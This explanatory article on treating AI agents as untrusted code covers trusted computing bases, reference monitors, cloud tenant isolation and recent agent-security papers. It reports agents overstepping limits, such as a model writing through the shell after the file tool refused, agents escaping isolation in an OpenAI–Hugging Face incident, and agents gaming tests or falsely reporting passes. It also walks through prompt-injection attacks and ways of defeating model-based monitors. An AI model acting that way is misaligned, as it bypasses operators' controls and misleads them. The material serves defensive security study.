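# Treating an AI agent as untrusted code: trust boundaries between infrastructure and agent

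## What an agent, a trusted computing base and a tenant are

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly requests actions through tools, together with the software that runs this loop. People use agents to write and repair programs, search the web, handle mail and operate other software. The model chooses each action as it runs, so nobody can review an agent's behaviour beforehand the way an engineer reviews source code. One response is to train the model to behave well. Another is to treat the agent as an operating system treats an unknown program, letting it run while something outside it controls what it can access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that training alone has never stopped a persistent attacker and that the second approach should complement it.

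Most of this vocabulary comes from the 1970s, when people who had no reason to trust one another began to share computers.

### The parts of an agent

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a private repository. A repository is a project's source code with its history, and a test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer. The job needs three outside services: a package registry, where the project downloads the libraries it depends on; a code host, which stores the repository and receives proposed changes; and a model API, the network service through which the agent's software reaches the model.

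The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or a network connection. The agent loop, or harness, is the ordinary program that sends context to the model, reads its output and carries out the requests in it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describe the companies' coding agents in these terms. Anthropic says the harness provides file access, command execution, permission checks, memory loading and the loop itself. Tools are the operations the loop offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The environment is whatever those tools act on.

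When the developer types her request, the loop combines it with standing instructions and a description of each tool, and sends the whole text to the model API. The reply includes a short structured passage that names the tool for running commands and gives the command that starts the tests. The reply is only text, so nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet. The loop parses it, may check it against a list of permitted commands or ask the developer, and then starts a process. To open files and connections, that process makes system calls, which are requests to the operating-system kernel, and the kernel grants or refuses them. The test fails again. The loop adds the error message to the context and sends it back, and the model replies with another tool call, such as a request to read the file named in the error. This repeats until the task is done, as Anthropic's *How the agent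 loop works* explains.

The model's text has no authority of its own. The authority belongs to the loop and the processes it starts, so whoever controls those controls what the text can do. A single call can also lead to many operations. When the model calls for the tests to be run, the loop receives only a one-line command, but the kernel handles every file and connection that the test code and its libraries open.

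### The trusted computing base

A security policy states what a system must allow and prevent. The coding agent's policy might allow it to change files in this repository, download packages, propose a change on the code host and call the model, and nothing else. The trusted computing base (TCB) is every component whose failure or compromise can break that policy. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in a US government glossary, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms" that enforce the policy, including hardware, firmware and software.

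*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base (TCB) as a small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For example, a system can fetch a digitally signed message from untrusted storage, because checking the signature will expose any alteration. The code that checks the signature is therefore part of the TCB, but the storage is not. A failure outside the TCB may still cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but it must never cause the system to grant access it should have refused. The coding agent may therefore fail to fix the test, or fix it badly, but it must not be able to publish the company's source code.

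The word "trusted" can be misleading because here it means "relied on", not "trustworthy". The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee who is seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is trusted but not trustworthy. Designers try to keep the number of trusted components small because the failure of any one of them can break the policy. Researchers disagree about whether the model is one of these components. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB) in many AI systems, whereas *Agent Security is a Systems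 Problem* places it outside the TCB.

### What the reference monitor must do

The reference monitor is the part of the TCB that checks each request against the policy. Anderson (1972) set out its requirements in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. He wrote the study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and can write and run any program. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop this user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

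The monitor compares every reference that a program makes, to data, to a device or to another program, with a list of what the user may do. One can picture a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson laid down three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
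2. It must always be invoked. If some program is exempt from the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and someone must be able to assure that those tests are complete.

He applied these to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, and so acted as a small reference monitor. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely,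 and testers had already broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

Anderson required the mechanism to be small because people can judge its security only if they can examine all of it. No known team of testers had yet failed to break into a system, he noted, and if one did fail, the owner would learn only that the system's security was unknown.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protection, two of which come up often in work on agents. One is complete mediation, the rule that every request to a protected resource must be checked. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, and it requires the monitor to have a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. A system that saves time by reusing an earlier approval deserves suspicion,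 because the authority behind that approval may have changed. A developer who clicks "always allow" in a coding agent creates this kind of reusable approval.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents, and added that if someone misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to examine. The developer of an ordinary application knows its task in advance and can write down the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task from the user's messages, and each new message may change it, so the permissions it needs are much harder to specify.

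### Tenants and the two sides of the boundary

The modern counterpart of Anderson's malicious user is the tenant, a customer whose workload shares a provider's hardware with the workloads of other customers who do not trust that tenant. A cloud provider may put a bank and an anonymous customer on the same physical machine and let both run any code they choose. The control plane is the provider's software that creates, schedules and manages these workloads. Tenants send requests to it but must never be able to alter it.

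In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the core of this arrangement, a supervisor program that gives each user a simulated computer, called a virtual machine, and protects itself from users with the same hardware that protects users from one another. They also warned that any mechanism users share could let information pass between them.

The same division applies to agents. Infrastructure means the hosts, isolation layers, gateways, credential stores and logs that the operator controls and the agent must not alter. Application space means everything the agent can read, write or run inside its boundary. The trust boundary is the line between them, and the infrastructure must treat whatever crosses it from the agent's side as possibly hostile. Inside its own space, the coding agent can delete its working copy of the repository or install a broken library, and the operator loses little because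 he can replace the space with a fresh one. An environment that limits code in this way is called a sandbox, and the several kinds of sandbox differ a good deal in strength.

### Three ways an agent does harm

Prompt injection is text in a document, page or tool output that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's request, the loop's standing instructions and the contents of the last file it read as one stream of tokens (fragments of text), and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts carry authority. Databases had a similar weakness, since a name typed into a web form could contain a command, and engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past attempts to keep the data separate,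 and that attempts to detect instructions hidden in it have done no better against attackers who adapt. The loop also can't forbid the model to act on what it reads, because a coding agent that ignored the repository's notes on how to run the tests would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load plug-ins while they run, where the new code is often welcome and the usual answer is to limit its access.

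An agent can do harm because outside text has hijacked it, because it is mistaken, or because it is pursuing a goal that its operator did not want. Suppose the coding agent uploads a file of passwords to a public website. It may have followed an instruction in a library comment, included the wrong file in a bug report, or looked for outside help because training had rewarded it for passing tests by any means. In all three cases, the process makes the same request at the boundary, to send the same bytes to the same address. According to Lampson and colleagues, a reference monitor uses the source of a request, the operation and the access rule to decide whether to allow it. The monitor does not consider motive, so if it refuses the upload in one case, it refuses it in all three, and nobody has to work out why the agent made the request first.

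Ignoring an agent's motive lets some misbehavior go undetected. If an agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code, a boundary that only limits access to files will not catch it, because the task required the permission the agent used.

Motive also affects how strong the boundary has to be. A mistake runs into a wall at random, whereas an attacker looks for the gap. Anderson's complaint about the systems of 1972 was that their designers had expected nothing worse than accidents. An agent's operator could slip into the same assumption, since most of what goes wrong on an ordinary day probably is accident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* asks for the harsher standard, under which every interface that the model can reach must withstand deliberate attack, as a kernel must cope with any system call from a hostile process. The paper points to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident,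 in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some of the model's safeguards reduced, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets.)

### The coding agent under the developer's own account

Now suppose the developer starts the coding agent on her laptop as an ordinary program, with no sandbox. This is a natural way to use one: Anthropic's *Claude Code* page describes the product as working within the developer's existing environment and with her tools. To the operating system, the agent then is the developer. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for the entity that holds permissions and answers for their use, and here the woman and the program are a single principal. Details vary, and some desktop systems ask before a program opens certain folders, but roughly speaking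 the agent can reach:

- the private repository, and every other repository and document in her home folder
- passwords and keys that she keeps in files, including those for servers and cloud accounts
- the code host with her own access, which usually covers far more than one repository
- the package registry, for downloads and, if she has saved the credentials, for publishing packages under her name
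- the model API, and the key that pays for it
- any address on the internet, plus whatever the company's internal network offers to her laptop
- other programs that run under her account, and the scripts that start whenever she logs in
- the agent loop's own settings, its list of permitted commands and its logs

The task needs the files of one repository, downloads from the registry, the right to propose one change on the code host, and calls to the model. Everything else on the list is unnecessary. The last item on the list is arguably the worst, because letting an agent rewrite its own permissions and the record of its actions violates Anderson's first requirement.

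Coding agents have some protection against this. Anthropic says Claude Code requires explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands. This check depends on the list of exceptions and on the attention of the person who answers the prompts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets such as API keys from the developer's machine and leak them to an attacker's server. The attack succeeded because the list of exceptions wrongly let one command run without asking. The kernel's file permissions didn't prevent it either, because the agent was running as the developer, who was allowed to read her own keys.

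## How the trusted computing base changes when the program is an agent

The text editor and music player on the developer's laptop could also read her API keys, because both run under her account, as the unsandboxed coding agent does. She has probably never thought of the editor or the player as a security problem.

She is being fairly reasonable. Programmers wrote the editor before it ran, their colleagues could review the source code, and thousands of other people run the same copy, so somebody would probably notice if it began to steal keys. The vendor's digital signature covers everything the editor can do until the next update, except through plug-ins. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that on Android, an app's developer also picks permissions from a fixed list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs each one. Malicious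 programs occasionally get past these checks, but reviewers do have a program to inspect.

Review, signing and testing don't justify trust in an agent the way they do for a conventional program. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent lacks a developer's intent, since the only statement of purpose is what the user typed, and a fixed program to analyse, since the agent in effect writes many small programs as it works. The vendor can still review and sign the agent loop, but the signature covers the code that parses a tool call and starts a process. The danger lies in the command inside the call, which the model had not written when the vendor signed. Testing has a similar limit, because a test shows what the model did with one repository on one day, and a changed sentence in one of the files might lead it to do something else.

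A developer who lets the agent act with her full authority relies on choices that nobody has examined, because the model has not made them yet.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) drops that reliance and assumes nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation. The security argument should hold whether the model is benign, has learned to game its reward during training, or carries a backdoor planted in its parameters.

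The paper applies this argument at the "action boundary", its term for the interfaces through which the agent can reach or change protected resources: file access, running commands, network traffic, and updates to state that outlasts the session. An authorised user, an administrator, or the application's developer writes the policy for that boundary, and nothing the agent reads can expand what the policy allows. Under the paper's definition, a forbidden request that the monitor blocks is not a security violation, however alarming the request was. People who work on model behaviour would usually treat the attempt as the failure.

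On this view, the TCB includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. Tools and their outputs mostly stay outside, but any part of a tool that enforcement relies on must be included. The monitor can have several parts, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, provided that together they intercept every relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

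Because the safety argument does not depend on the model, the operator can replace the model without redoing the argument. Developers switch their coding agents to new models every few months, and a safety case based on one model's test results would lapse with each switch. However, the argument holds only if everything inside the TCB can withstand deliberate attack by the model. A well-behaved model still helps because it makes fewer forbidden requests, but the operator can't count on good behavior.

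The position also guarantees less than it may appear to. A monitor can perfectly enforce a policy that fails to capture what the user meant, and the paper treats this gap between policy and intent as an open research problem. The paper also leaves false statements by the model out of scope. For example, a coding agent that falsely reports that a test passed does not cross a trust boundary.

### Where recent papers draw the line

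Writers disagree over whether the model belongs in the TCB partly because some are describing existing products and others are prescribing better ones. A component is in the TCB if its failure can break the policy, even if the designer's diagram places it outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* criticizes Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, for having its language model in the TCB. Writers also define the TCB differently. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as something the attacker cannot influence, and a model that reads strangers' emails could never meet that standard.

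Some papers deliberately include the model in the trusted computing base (TCB). *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the model's weights and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) among the trusted components. The same section calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before running it. One can reconcile the two descriptions by distinguishing the stored weights, which an attacker might tamper with, from the model's output, which an attacker can influence without changing the weights. But if validation caught every forbidden action, tampered weights couldn't break the security policy, so the weights wouldn't need to be in the TCB. Including them implies that some of the security depends on the model. An operator who rents a model over an API must then trust weights she cannot inspect.

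A design that excludes the agent's model from the trusted computing base (TCB) may still include other models as guards. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer with only three openings through which an agent can reach its model, tools and storage. Its list of trusted components contains no language model, but elsewhere the paper places the logic of all the protective layers inside the TCB. Two of those layers use language models, one to screen incoming text for manipulation and one to judge whether an action fits the user's goal. The operator therefore depends on classifiers, and the paper concedes that an attacker who understands the text-screening one can target its blind spots. Fixed rules run before the model that judges actions, and Linux kernel restrictions apply after it, so a classifier's mistake does not by itself give an attacker control of the machine.

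*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also lets a language model judge doubtful actions, but keeps the model out of the TCB by separating confinement from authorization. Confinement means that no effect leaves the agent's virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is wholly hostile. Authorization means that the monitor releases only what it should, and the paper offers measurements of this but no guarantee. The judging model decides only the cases that the written policy leaves open. If an attacker fools it, confinement still holds, but the monitor may release something harmful.

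*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer that tracks what each agent process may do, and counts the human operator as part of the TCB whenever the system accepts her approval. Few designs acknowledge this so openly. The operator has to be trusted because a wrong approval can break the policy, and she may be tired or impatient after dozens of prompts. Zhang limits the damage by requiring several conditions at once, so that approval cannot give the agent a permission it never had.

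| Source | Inside the TCB | Outside | What the operator takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host, isolation, policy, monitor | Model; most tools and their outputs | An explicit policy, and a TCB that withstands attack by the model |
| Hempel and colleagues | Host, isolation layer, monitor | The whole agent, its model, and the model that judges doubtful actions | Trust that the model provider does not collude with the attacker |
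| Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, local security kernel, three openings, part of the Linux kernel; by implication, two model-based checks | The agent | Classifiers with blind spots, and the job of closing every path round the openings |
| Zhang | Runtime software, Python interpreter, storage, host, and the human who approves | Model output, add-on skills, generated code | Careful approvers, and a large amount of trusted software |
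| Dehghantanha | Model weights, system prompt, sandboxes and validators, secret storage, internal document index | User inputs, outside content, tool outputs | Protection of the weights and prompt, as well as validation of what the model produces |

Hempel and colleagues need their assumption about the provider because their monitor treats the connection to the model as internal to the agent and does not police it. An operator who runs the model inside the isolated environment can drop the assumption.

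Anderson would have objected to the size of all these designs. The commercial operating system he found too large to analyse was far smaller than a modern host kernel. Zhang's TCB also includes the desktop interface, when the operator turns it on, and the supply chain of the packages it uses. Zou and colleagues explicitly do not claim a small TCB. Moving the model out of the TCB removes the component that is hardest to verify, but the rest is still too large for anyone to read in full.

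### The probabilistic TCB

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an operator who relies on a language model to enforce a rule has a probabilistic trusted computing base (TCB). They compare this to a memory protection in which processors mark a region of memory as data so that nothing stored there can run as code. Much of the defence against older kinds of attack depends on this protection working every time. Relying on a language model is like building the same defence on a marker that works only with some probability.

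Cryptography rests on probabilities, as a language model does, yet *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts it as a sound basis because there are strong mathematical reasons to think that an attacker cannot improve the odds. Someone who guesses at a 128-bit key a billion times a second for a hundred years has about one chance in 10^20 of finding it. Nobody can offer a comparable bound on the chance that a language model will fail under attack.

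Suppose a model-based monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, and suppose for the moment that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the monitor stops all of n attempts is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance that at least one forbidden request gets past the monitor is 1% for a single attempt, just under 10% for 10 attempts, one half for 69, about 63% for 100, and about 95% for 300. With a better monitor, the chance still climbs with each attempt, but more slowly. If the monitor misses only one forbidden request in 10,000, the attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance. That would be a serious obstacle to a person typing by hand, but much less of one to an attacker who generates attempts with software, or who posts a single poisoned web page that thousands of agents read, since each reading is another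 attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, and sometimes this helps the defender. If a monitor always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating a refused request will never work. But an attacker who notices this will try different wordings. Suppose there are 100 ways to word a forbidden request, and exactly one gets past the monitor every time. An attacker who picks a wording at random on each try has a 39% chance of success within 50 tries. One who never repeats a failed wording has a 50% chance, and is certain to succeed by the hundredth try. She can then keep using the wording that worked, so a monitor that misses only 1% of the wordings will miss every request she sends from then on.

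Real attackers do more than avoid repetition. Christodorescu and colleagues note that language models represent text in a continuous space, where search and optimisation methods can efficiently find inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation. The 99% figure also came from a set of test requests, and attackers can send requests outside that set. Adding a second model as a check helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% would together miss one request in 10,000, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers prepared one input against the main model and another against its guard, then combined them to defeat both.

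Christodorescu and colleagues see some hope in tying a model's decisions to outside facts. One system they cite uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood which service she wanted. Even so, they think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic TCB.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks from 2024 and 2025 on real agent products and tools, and identifies which of five established security principles each system violated. Three of the principles are familiar: least privilege, complete mediation and a tamper-resistant TCB. The fourth, secure information flow, requires that sensitive data reach only places the policy has cleared, even if the agent was allowed to read it. The fifth, the human weak link, is that designers must expect people to misread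 prompts, misconfigure policies and write bugs.

| Product and outcome | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: private data such as emails leaked | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Devin: the agent's file system became reachable from the internet | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| ChatGPT memory: later conversations leaked | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
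| Amp: the attacker's commands ran on the developer's machine | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| DeepSeek: the attacker took over an account | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Command-line tools with a model inside: the attacker gained influence over the terminal | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ChatGPT Operator: personal details leaked from a logged-in site | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Devin: stored secrets leaked | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Cursor: repository secrets or cloud credentials leaked | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
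| Claude Code: API keys leaked | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Computer-use agent: the attacker's commands ran | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The paper's prose and table differ slightly. In the ChatGPT case, text from an untrusted page entered the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The prose also lists a least-privilege failure that the table omits, because the app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request required it. For Cursor, the table omits the failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance listed in the prose. For ChatGPT Operator, the table includes the human weak link, while the prose lists only information flow. A count from the prose would give 7, 3, 4, 11 and 1.

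Information flow is the only failure common to all eleven cases, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Ten of them rest on the published findings of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-authored the earlier paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, and most of them demonstrate data theft. The counts therefore don't measure how common each failure is in the field. The category also covers both hostile text flowing in and secrets flowing out, so it would be surprising if any prompt injection fell outside it.

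The cases are more useful for tracing how a failure unfolds. In the Amp attack, the policy on which commands ran without approval was in a settings file inside the application space, where the agent could write to it. Hostile text only had to make the agent edit that file. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring human approval for any edit. Several other remedies are harder to carry out. For Cursor, the paper recommends restricting the agent to the directories it is working on, but acknowledges that the right directories may depend on the prompt. Nobody has rebuilt these products with the principles in place and repeated the attacks, so the claim that the principles would have prevented them is untested.

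### Testing the checks in three command-line agents

More direct evidence comes from *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which takes 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looks for the counterpart of each in current agents. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs, and ordinary programs run in ring 3. The title is a metaphor, since an agent usually has its user's authority and not the kernel's. But the agent has no lower privilege level for material that deserves less trust, so a sentence in a downloaded file can lead to actions with the same authority as the user's own request.

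Only 11 of the 116 mechanisms carried over intact. Another 26 are weaker because they depend on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. Li and colleagues regard this category as the most dangerous because the system looks protected. Fourteen work so differently that the classical reasoning no longer applies, and 65 are missing, including audit records that the agent cannot alter and limits on resource use. Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation, source code and research papers. For 84 mechanisms, the researchers had only their own analysis.

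The researchers tested 25 mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls directly. This applies the untrusted-model position as a test, since it shows what the agent loop will block no matter what a model requests. Of the 25 verdicts, 16 matched the earlier analysis, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 changed from "missing" to "weakened".

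Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. In that mode, the shell, which is the tool for running commands, could write to the same place in all three agents. When the real model did the task in Gemini CLI, it ended up writing the file through the shell in all five runs, and in four of them the file tool had refused first. Nobody had told the model to evade any restrictions. In Anderson's terms, the check was not always invoked, because it applied to the file tool but not to the shell.

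Users can avoid this particular gap by keeping the normal modes, in which Codex CLI applies a sandbox enforced by the kernel and Claude Code asks for approval. Other findings came from inside the agents:

- With approvals off, every agent could write to its own settings file. The researchers did not check whether the agent then adopted the changes.
- When a user resumed an earlier session, all three agents loaded a forged entry from the saved transcript as if the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each.
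- A sub-agent, which is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, could write outside the project whenever its parent could, in all 45 runs.
- Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process carried on.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a language model to approve or refuse actions. When the researchers gave these monitors broken or missing model replies, both refused the action every time, as a monitor should. Codex CLI's monitor approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. But each monitor reads text written by the agent it is judging, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. The researchers did not try to persuade either monitor to approve a dangerous action, so these results do not provide a miss rate for the formula above.

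Li and colleagues argue that rules that exist only in the prompt, such as "stay in this directory", fail all three of Anderson's requirements, though they ran no experiment to test this. The model may not follow the rules, so the check can be bypassed. The rules share the model's input with the untrusted text they are meant to control, so that text can override them. Their effect also depends on a neural network that nobody can verify. Methods that train the model to rank its instructions, or to keep instructions apart from data, partly meet the first requirement and fail the other two. The researchers judge that a host sandbox meets all three, but they assessed sandboxing as a kind of mechanism, not any particular product.

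These experiments are small and tied to particular product versions and a single model. The researchers calculate that when all five trials give the same result, the true rate could still be as low as 57%. How much the 65 missing mechanisms matter also depends on where one draws the TCB. Hempel and colleagues treat the agent as a single untrusted unit, so for them a lack of protection among its parts does not weaken confinement. It still matters to a user who wants one sub-agent to have less access than another, because a boundary around the whole agent cannot enforce that difference.

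### Would a sufficiently robust model be enough?

As models improve, readers may wonder whether controls outside the model are necessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* grants that defences built into the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that external controls require engineering effort and make the agent slower and less useful. A model can also recognise things that no rule about files or addresses can express, such as whether a paragraph is confidential.

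Some results from Li and colleagues support this objection, because the model's good behaviour made up for missing protection. In one experiment, a file changed while the agent was working on it. Most of the tools had no check against overwriting the change, but the model preserved it in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file. In another, a note with a false date had no effect in 30 runs because the model looked up the date itself.

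The same model behaved differently depending on which agent program ran it. On a task involving a machine on the internal network, it connected to that machine in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI, and none in Claude Code. When the researchers asked it to read a secret belonging to another process, it printed the secret in every run in Codex CLI and in four of five in Claude Code, but masked it every time in Gemini CLI. They suspect that the system prompts and the choice of tools explain the network results, though they did not separate the causes. If so, robustness depends on more than the model, and a vendor could weaken it with an ordinary update to the agent loop.

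*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two more reasons for doubt. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so if the model's reading of them is the only authorization, a misreading can authorize an action that nobody intended. The model's behaviour also varies between runs, and removing the randomness would not solve this, because an attacker could still change the input. The paper also compares language models with image-recognition models, which researchers spent years hardening against deliberately altered pictures while attackers kept getting through. Language models have so far followed the same course. This history does not prove that a robust model is impossible, but it does make it imprudent to give an agent access to production servers on the expectation that one will be built.

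When something goes wrong under an explicit policy, an engineer can trace the decision to the rule behind it and check that rule against a specification. If she then narrows the set of permitted actions, everything the policy excluded before remains excluded, as long as the enforcement is correct. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because a fix for one kind of request may reopen a problem with another.

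The model's quality still matters, because the operator depends on the model for everything the policy permits, such as edits to the test file. The paper favours using both kinds of defence, with the model reasoning about the task and separate mechanisms authorizing its actions. Whether a capable enough agent could break those mechanisms is a separate objection.

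## What cloud providers assume about their tenants, and how far it applies to agents

Cloud providers have spent years running unreviewed code for strangers on machines that hundreds of customers share. An operator can use their methods to isolate an agent from the host and from other workloads. However, providers built these methods to protect customers from one another, not to protect a customer from its own program.

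### The hostile tenant

AWS Lambda, a service of Amazon's cloud division (AWS), runs small programs, called functions, that customers upload. A function runs when something happens, such as a web request or the arrival of a file. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes how AWS runs these functions, reports that they may contain any Linux program and that a significant share include ready-made ones. AWS therefore couldn't rely on a programming language's safety rules to confine the code, because a ready-made program need not follow them.

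The AWS engineers wanted to prevent functions from gaining privileges on the host, reading or inferring a neighbour's data, or passing information through hidden channels. They also had to stop a busy function from slowing down the others. Each virtual machine has its own guest kernel, separate from the host kernel that runs the physical machine. The customer's code generally gets full use of the guest kernel. The design treats that kernel as untrusted too, so a tenant who finds a flaw in it gains only what the provider had already allowed for.

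Providers accept these risks because sharing makes the service cheap. A server of the time had up to a terabyte of memory, while the smallest functions used 128 megabytes, so it took about 8,000 of them to fill one machine.

Lambda's first design gave each customer separate virtual machines and used containers inside them to keep that customer's functions apart. A container is a group of processes that the kernel separates from the rest, although all the containers on a machine share that kernel. AWS disliked this design partly because containers get much of their security from blocking system calls, and the more calls the provider blocks, the more customers' programs break. Fixed-size virtual machines were also hard to fill efficiently.

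In 2018 AWS began moving customers to a design that gives every function slot its own microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices. A slot is a prepared environment that runs one function and handles one request at a time. Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor (VMM) that AWS wrote for the purpose, sets up each microVM. Slots lasted at most 12 hours, so AWS could switch a customer over by replacing old slots with microVM-based ones as they expired.

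AWS still sells something close to the older design. AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances* describes a version of Lambda that runs functions in containers on servers in the customer's own account. AWS's *Security and permissions* warns that these containers are not a security boundary, and that all functions assigned to the same pool of servers must trust one another. A customer who chooses this version has to decide which of her own functions she trusts enough to share a pool.

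### How a request reaches the customer's code

In the architecture of Agache and colleagues, a request to run a function goes through these steps:

1. A front end authenticates the caller, checks that the caller may run this function, and loads the function's details.
2. The front end asks the Worker Manager, a router that tracks which servers have an idle slot for the function. If there is none, the Worker Manager asks another service, Placement, to have a server create one.
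3. The front end sends the contents of the request straight to the chosen server, where a process called the MicroManager receives them.
4. The MicroManager passes them over a network connection to the shim, a small control process inside the microVM.
5. The customer's code runs. The result, or an error, returns to the MicroManager, which forwards it to the front end and so to the caller.

AWS does not trust what the shim sends back to the MicroManager. The MicroManager is part of the control plane, which serves all customers, and the shim runs inside a microVM that serves one function of one customer. AWS supplies the shim, but the customer's code runs on the same kernel and may have taken it over, so a reply that appears to come from the shim may come from that code. The MicroManager can pass the reply on as data, but it would be unsafe to rely on information in the reply about the reply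 itself, such as which slot it came from.

The customer's code also has another route to the host. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the server, which emulates the guest's disk and network card. The guest controls the input to these devices, so a bug in the emulation might let it run code inside the Firecracker process. To limit the damage, AWS uses a wrapper called the jailer to sandbox Firecracker before the guest starts. Firecracker then has access to few files besides its own program and that microVM's disk, and it can't see the server's other processes. It can make only 24 kinds of system call, with limits on their arguments, plus 30 device-control requests. An attacker who took control of Firecracker would still need another flaw, probably in the host kernel, to reach another microVM.

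Firecracker also limits how much disk and network traffic each microVM can generate. The guest kernel could in principle apply these limits, but, as Agache and colleagues write, "we do not trust the guest to implement its own limits".

An agent loop that runs inside a sandbox is in the same position as the shim. Even if the operator wrote the loop, its reports deserve no more trust than the model's own once the model can run commands in the same sandbox.

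### When one agent serves many users

Lambda uses each slot for many requests, one after another. Agache and colleagues show this with a three-line function that adds one to a number and returns it. Successive calls return a rising count because the process and its memory survive between calls. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, AWS never reuses an environment for a different customer or function version, but data can persist for hours between requests to the same version.

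This works when everyone who calls the function is allowed to share the data it keeps between calls. But suppose a company offers an agent that helps the public with tax returns. AWS treats the company as one customer and the agent as one function, but the agent's users are strangers to one another. If the agent saves one person's return in a temporary folder, it may find the file there when it helps the next person.

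Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, gives every session its own microVM and destroys it when the session ends. In *Seven Years of Firecracker*, Brooker (2025), an AWS engineer and one of Firecracker's designers, explains that Lambda's model was not rich enough because agents do many kinds of work on behalf of different customers. AgentCore sessions can still affect one another through a memory service or a shared tool, but those channels are explicit, which makes the system easier to reason about.

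A session can include many requests from one user. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that, by default, the microVM stops after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total. AWS then wipes its memory, and its files are lost unless the customer has set up persistent storage.

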